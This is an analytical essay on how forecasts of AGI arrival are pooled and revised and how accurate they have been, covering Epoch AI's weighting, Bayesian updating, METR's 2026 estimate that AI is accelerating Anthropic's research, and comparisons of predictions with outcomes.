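In 2023 Epoch AI combined ten published forecasts using both the mean and the geometric mean of odds. Eight staff members weighted each forecast by how much they trusted it, and Epoch AI averaged their weights.

Among the five models, Cotra's received 50% of the weight and Davidson's 28%. A model based on past changes in the mode of economic production received 16%. The last two, about scientific insights and emulating human brains, received 3% each. Among the five judgement-based forecasts, Samotsvety's received 40% of the weight, Metaculus's 23%, Cotra's personal forecast 17%, Karnofsky's 12% and the 2022 AI Impacts survey 8%.

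| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, by weighted mean | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 |
| Judgements, by weighted geometric mean of odds | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 |

Epoch AI used the arithmetic mean for models because each model rests on its own assumptions, so its weight can represent the probability that those assumptions are right. It used the geometric mean for people's judgements because each person had already taken many considerations into account.

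The choice of pooling rule explains little of the 44-year gap between the medians. When applied to the models' published probabilities, the mean gives a 29% chance by 2050 and the geometric mean of odds gives 24%, and both give 51% by 2100. (These figures differ slightly from the table because Epoch AI pooled fitted curves.) The weights matter more. One staff member gave Cotra's model 83% of the weight and another gave it 14%, and their weights imply chances of 41% and 16% by 2050.

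Averaging the two medians to get 2067 would be a mistake because it would count the same models twice. Epoch AI regarded the models as starting points and the judgements as conclusions that might already take the models into account. Cotra appears in both lists, Karnofsky drew on several of the models, and some of Samotsvety's forecasters gave substantial weight to an approach like Davidson's.

Epoch AI's figures reflect opinion in early 2023, but the methods still give different dates. In April 2026, RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* found central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets and models based on computing power, compared with 2047 and 2116 from the two questions in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. It describes the shift towards earlier dates as a robust signal but the specific dates as unreliable.

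The review advises decision-makers to look at the beliefs behind the forecasts instead of averaging the forecasts as if each were a separate data point. People who think scaling up current methods is enough expect AGI by the early 2030s. Estimates from those who think deep learning needs new ideas range from the 2030s to the 2050s or later. A third group doubts that capable AI would change the economy quickly, which is compatible with either view about when AGI will arrive.

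### Estimates of different thresholds

A pooled probability has a clear meaning only if the forecasts concern the same event. The Good Judgment superforecasters gave an 80% probability to APS systems by 2070 and 40% to AGI. The mean of those figures, 60%, does not estimate the probability of either event.

One solution is to convert each forecast to the same threshold before pooling. Suppose someone gives AGI a 40% chance by 2070 and thinks APS systems are 98% likely to be feasible by then if AGI exists and 65% likely if it doesn't. Their probability for APS systems is 0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 65%, or about 78%. An AGI forecast of 40% and an APS forecast of 80% may therefore reflect almost complete agreement. The conversion requires an accurate estimate of how likely APS systems are without AGI (65% in this example), which few forecasters have stated.

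Averaging is correct when the uncertainty is about what a definition means. One superforecaster found "strategic awareness" ambiguous and gave two answers, one for each definition. Carlsmith was right to average them, provided that both definitions were equally likely to be the intended one.

Even the twelve reviewers' answers mix thresholds to some extent. Aschenbrenner and Soares seem to have had different systems in mind from Carlsmith's. Leaving them out changes the geometric mean of odds only from 68% to 70%, because one gave a low figure and the other a high one.

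Epoch AI's judgement-based list combines forecasts for more kinds of milestone: HLMI, a set of Metaculus tests, a Turing test and transformative AI. Epoch AI therefore warned readers to treat the result with extra caution. Its 57% probability by 2050 is a fair summary of how soon these forecasters expected something very powerful, but it isn't a forecast of APS systems.

### Agreement from shared sources

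Three estimates of the probability of APS systems by 2070 are close together: Carlsmith's 65%, the reviewers' median of 70%, and the superforecasters' first median of 67.5%. The reviewers and superforecasters had read Carlsmith's report, which includes his figure, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than it would be if they had not.

A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If *n* forecasters make errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, their average is as accurate as that of

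n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, the twelve reviewers are worth 12/6.5, or fewer than two independent ones. Adding more reviewers with the same correlation could never bring the total above two. Nobody knows the true correlation for questions about 2070, but forecasters who read the same reports and talk to one another are unlikely to have one near zero.

The RAND review has the same difficulty. It treats the shift towards earlier dates as stronger evidence because surveys, markets and models all show it, and it describes these sources as independent. But it also says that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can correlate their errors, and that the field has few independent models.

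The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the first 38 questions to resolve from the 2022 persuasion tournament. On these, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters. Yet on four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. The mean, median and geometric mean of odds always fall between the lowest and highest forecasts, so none of them can correct an error that everyone shares. Extremising the superforecasters' 9.7% away from 50% would have made it less accurate.

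## How estimates are revised, and how earlier ones have fared

A forecaster who learns nothing new about AI still has to revise a forecast as the years pass. The Good Judgment superforecasters gave AGI a 12% chance of arriving by January 2043 and a 40% chance by January 2070. If AGI has not arrived by January 2043, that 12% is ruled out. Of the remaining 88 percentage points, 28 fall between 2043 and 2070, so the chance by 2070 drops from 40% to 28/88, or about 32%. If the probability is spread evenly between the stated dates, the median moves from 2085 to 2094.

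No one has changed their mind in this example. The annual hazards after 2043 are the same as before, because a hazard is already conditional on AI not having arrived yet. Carlsmith's 65% shrinks in the same way, to about 61% if the hazard is constant and APS systems are still not feasible at the end of 2026.

Evidence changes the hazards themselves. Bayes' rule, written in odds, gives the size of the change:

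new odds = old odds × P(evidence if AI arrives by the date) / P(evidence if it doesn't)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that APS systems will be feasible by 2030, which is odds of 1 to 3. A company is about to test whether its best model can finish a month-long research project alone. The forecaster gives the model a 60% chance of succeeding if APS systems will be feasible by 2030, and a 20% chance if they won't. Success is three times as likely if they will be feasible, so it would raise the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. Failure is half as likely (40% against 80%), so it would lower the odds to 1 to 6, or about 14%.

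The size of the revision depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, not on how impressive the result looks. If the forecaster had expected success with 95% probability in one case and 90% in the other, a success would raise the forecast from 25% to only 26%.

A year without a large jump in AI progress is also evidence about arrival dates. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought METR's 50% time horizon to eight hours by August. Instead, the horizon was doubling about every 135 days, faster than the 185 days in 2024 but without the jump that the earliest arrival dates depended on.

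### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, a single report changed many forecasts. METR staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, had spent 11 weeks examining how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they conducted about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

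The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how hard the tasks are give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. METR found a ratio of 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

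METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation, but thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

Readers cannot check most of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. An outside forecaster therefore has to apply Bayes' rule to METR's verdict instead of to the data. This means estimating how much more likely METR would be to report a doubling if one had occurred than if it had not. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration,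 which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the verdict.

The assessment also showed how little information forecasters had in the summer. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup and described it as plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

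A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training computation. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour must become four to nine times as productive, the square of the previous figure.
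3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff voted with emoji and put their own speedup at about 12 times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but 12 is far above the coding uplift of 2 that Kokotajlo had assumed in August. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had defined an uplift of 4 in advance: the company would be indifferent between having the AI and having technical staff who could do four hours of work in every hour. Its author thought such an uplift very unlikely at the time, but promised to shorten their timelines radically if it turned out to be real, which makes the evidence harder to explain away later.

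### From a speedup to a date

Five days after METR published its estimate, Lifland and colleagues used it to make a new forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher. They attributed a 1.7-fold speedup to AI (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.74). They then went back to the AI Futures Model, which simulates thousands of futures with different inputs. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November.

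The forecasters kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure. In those futures, the median arrival date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. This method applies Bayes' rule to whole futures, since each one keeps its weight only if it fits the evidence.

When the forecasters also required the futures to match a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, the estimated arrival date became later. Most futures that passed the November filter had risen very steeply from a lower speedup in May, so the added requirement favored futures with slower growth. Suppose that the speedup minus 1 grows by a constant factor each month, and that a Superhuman AI Researcher needs a fivefold speedup. A future that went from 1.05 in May to 1.7 in November reaches fivefold in about four more months, while one that went from 1.2 to 1.7 needs about eight.

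Simpler methods gave later dates than the filtered model did. Extrapolating AI's research judgement in a straight line gave July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research it had automated gave late 2027, and extending the staff's own estimates of their uplift gave mid-2028. Weighing all of this, every forecaster on the team expected the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. They put the chance of TED-AI arriving before 2028 at 35–65%. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo's model had given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

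### Trusting a model that has just missed

Filtering shows what to expect if the model is right and the speedup is 1.7. But an outcome to which the model gave such a low probability is also evidence that the model is wrong.

Suppose that in August a forecaster was 90% confident in the model and put the other 10% on a different account of AI progress. A 1.7-fold speedup by November had a 4% chance under the model and a 30% chance under the alternative. After the speedup is observed, Bayes' rule reduces the odds in the model's favour from 9:1 to 1.2:1, so confidence in the model drops to about 55%. The model's estimate of February 2027 then gets only that share of the weight in the forecaster's overall view, and the rest has to come from the alternative.

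The surviving futures may also be an unusual sample, because they are the few in which several inputs happened to take extreme values together. Such a combination could match the speedup and still be wrong about what follows. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the error but reached no strong conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain mistakes.

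The speedup is also uncertain. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the speedup in total progress implies that AI contributed a factor of 1.2 to 2.4. If the true value is near the lower end, the August model was not far off, and there is less reason to move the date.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

The blogger nostalgebraist makes the strongest public challenge to the AI-driven explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anthropic's models began improving faster by a similar factor in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the industry's best models should now be improving about four times as fast as they were before the first,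 but they aren't. Anthropic may instead have benefited from the same training method a year later.

METR's lower figure for all developers, 1.4, fits this account. The redacted evidence may contradict the account, but outsiders can't tell. If the cause was a one-off gain from a training method, progress should continue at its new pace, but if it was AI assistance, progress should keep accelerating.

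dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also matched the data quite well. This reduces the acceleration without removing it.

Neither objection would bring back the August dates. Lifland and colleagues' straight-line extrapolation assumes no further acceleration from automation, yet still reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. Its weakness is instead that research judgement is hard to measure and may not follow a straight line.

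Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the date when AI fully automates AI research from what happens afterwards. He moved strongly towards an earlier date because AI was further along and improving faster than he had realised. He moved only moderately towards expecting progress to keep accelerating after full automation. A twofold speedup shows that a shortage of computing power for experiments has not held research back so far, but such a shortage could still do so later.

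Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the updates but questioned their size. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a somewhat under 50% chance of arriving in 2027, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also thought most of the revision was overdue. Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in a document about Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier, and staff at the leading companies had been saying for months that progress was very fast. A forecaster who had believed them would have found little new in METR's report.

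### How the medians have moved

The AI Futures Project's forecasters have moved their dates in both directions since they published *AI 2027*.

| Forecast made | Threshold | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| End of 2025 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
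| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Lifland moved his estimate later twice in 2025. He changed it to 2033 in July, after corrections to the team's model and evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. In November he changed it to 2035, after early results from the new model.

Kokotajlo and colleagues give several reasons for the April 2026 revision. METR had improved its time-horizon test, new models had scored well on it, and Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. The forecasters also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting early automation. They reasoned that if nobody at the companies had expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then,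 so the fact that some did expect it had to count slightly in favour.

Some of the changes in the table do not reflect new evidence. The August forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, which the earlier ones did not clearly assume. That difference alone would bring the dates forward. The last row uses a different threshold, but a Superhuman AI Researcher would normally be harder to build than an Automated Coder, so Lifland's forecast moved by at least two years between August and November, and probably by more.

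Metaculus's medians have a longer history. In April 2021, Carlsmith found a median of 2038 for what was probably the question about weakly general AI. Two years later, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* reported that the median was a little over two years away. The median is now September 2027, about two years later than the 2023 estimate. The delay may be due more to the question's rules, which require a single system to pass all four tests, than to doubts about AI. The median for the harder question was about ten years away in 2023 and is now earlier, at April 2030.

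The median date for the harder question drifted later throughout 2021, then moved sharply earlier in 2022 and early 2023. Commenters on the post disagreed about the cause. One looked for an event around December 2021 that might have started the shift and found none. Another saw a single sharp shift in early 2022 and little movement afterwards.

### Why revisions should be hard to predict

The forecaster awaiting the month-long research test expects to be at 50% if the model succeeds and 14% if it fails. The chance of success is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20%, or 30%. The average of the two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 14%, or 25%, the same as the current forecast. This holds for any evidence and any consistent set of probabilities, so someone who expects to be at 40% next month should already be at 40%.

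The individual steps can still be lopsided. In most months AI does not arrive, so the probability for a fixed year falls slightly and the median date moves slightly later. In a rare month it does arrive, and the probability jumps to 100%. A slow drift towards later dates is therefore not a sign of a mistake, but a long series of moves towards earlier dates is more suspicious.

A run of revisions in the same direction is more suspicious the longer it is. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, six in a row would go the same way one time in 32. Three in a row would do so one time in four, so the AI Futures Project's three successive moves in 2026 towards earlier dates prove very little. Runs also look more predictable in hindsight than they were. If AI is developing quickly, most new evidence will favour early arrival, and even a perfect forecaster will keep moving their estimate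 earlier until the question is settled.

A better test is whether events fall within forecasters' ranges. In January 2026 Cotra predicted METR's 50% time horizon for the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. By early March, seven weeks later, she was guessing more than 100 hours, well outside the range she had considered likely. She had started from the 2019–2025 trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, and added only a small allowance for the possibility that a faster trend had begun. She titled her revision *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR may never be able to determine the right figure, since its tasks don't reliably measure horizons that long.

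Extrapolating from past revisions works badly. A commenter on the Metaculus post fitted a line to the forecasts for the harder question and found that the predicted date was moving 5.5 years earlier each year. On that trend, the predicted date would match the current date on 9 October 2025, or on 31 October 2023 if the line was fitted only to forecasts from 2022 onwards. Both days passed without a system that satisfied the question. If forecasters react too slowly to evidence, the remedy is to revise further at once, but their past slowness isn't enough to determine how far.

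### Who has been right so far

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI and took part in the LEAP forecasting panel, compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and someone who expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months to come true would have done well.

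| What was forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
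| AI solving a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd forecast higher scores than most panellists on both tests, but his forecasts were still far too low. He attributes this to two mistakes. He placed his forecasts about halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but the faster trend continued. He also thought of test scores as rising by equal amounts, when a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. His median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may have been too high. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic output or employment.

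The persuasion tournament's four resolved measures of AI progress all favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters'. On average, the experts gave the outcomes a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. If each group had given its average to every outcome, and the outcomes were independent, the record would favour the experts by about 40 to 1. But AI advancing faster than expected probably explains all four outcomes. Treated as a single outcome, they favour the experts by only 2.5 to 1.

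Unlike most forecasts, *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the speed in their scenario, a figure they raised to about 75% by July 2026. The best score on a standard programming test in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with 85% in the scenario. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as in the central version of their model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on their published graph, which contained an error.

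In the scenario, the takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence happens during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or months 32 to 51. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to around December 2028. The forecasters expected the takeoff somewhat later than the 65% figure implied because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow. They were grading their own work, though they published every prediction and result.

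### From short-range accuracy to arrival dates

An arrival date depends on how fast AI is improving and how much improvement the threshold requires. The resolved questions test only forecasts of speed. Two people could have predicted the same FrontierMath score and still disagree by decades about when APS systems will arrive, because one thinks mathematical ability is most of what a powerful planner needs and the other doesn't.

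The indicator most relevant to automated research, AI's effect on the speed of AI research, has also been the most erratic. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that it was behind the pace of their scenario, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of its starting level. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that it was five months ahead, so anyone who had used the February finding to judge the scenario would have been misled about 2027.

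Progress on easy-to-check tasks may be weaker evidence of progress on other work than forecasters assumed. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its author had expected AI's time horizon on easy-to-check software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it turned out to be around 20 times as long. Most of the questions on which forecasters underestimated the speed of progress concern work that is easy to check, unlike choosing research projects or planning around other people's power.

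Even so, most of the errors have been in the same direction, and forecasters should correct for that. Of the questions that have resolved, the mathematics question is the closest to a forecast of an arrival date. The researchers' median implied a wait of about 29 years, and the actual wait was less than two. That is a good reason to distrust late dates from similar surveys, such as 2047 for HLMI, though AI has done unusually well in mathematics. It is also a reason to raise the superforecasters' 12% probability of AGI by 2043. Their 80% probability of APS systems by 2070 has less room to rise, and better knowledge of how fast AI is improving now would change it less.

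Forecasters' record is weakest outside technology. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024, but the scenario's political and cultural predictions were mostly wrong. Nardo argues that politics and economics will increasingly determine how AI develops, so forecasters' past success is becoming a poorer guide to their future accuracy. This matters less for Carlsmith's premise, which requires only that such AI be feasible. However, an early ban on research could delay feasibility too, and these track records don't show that forecasters can predict a ban.
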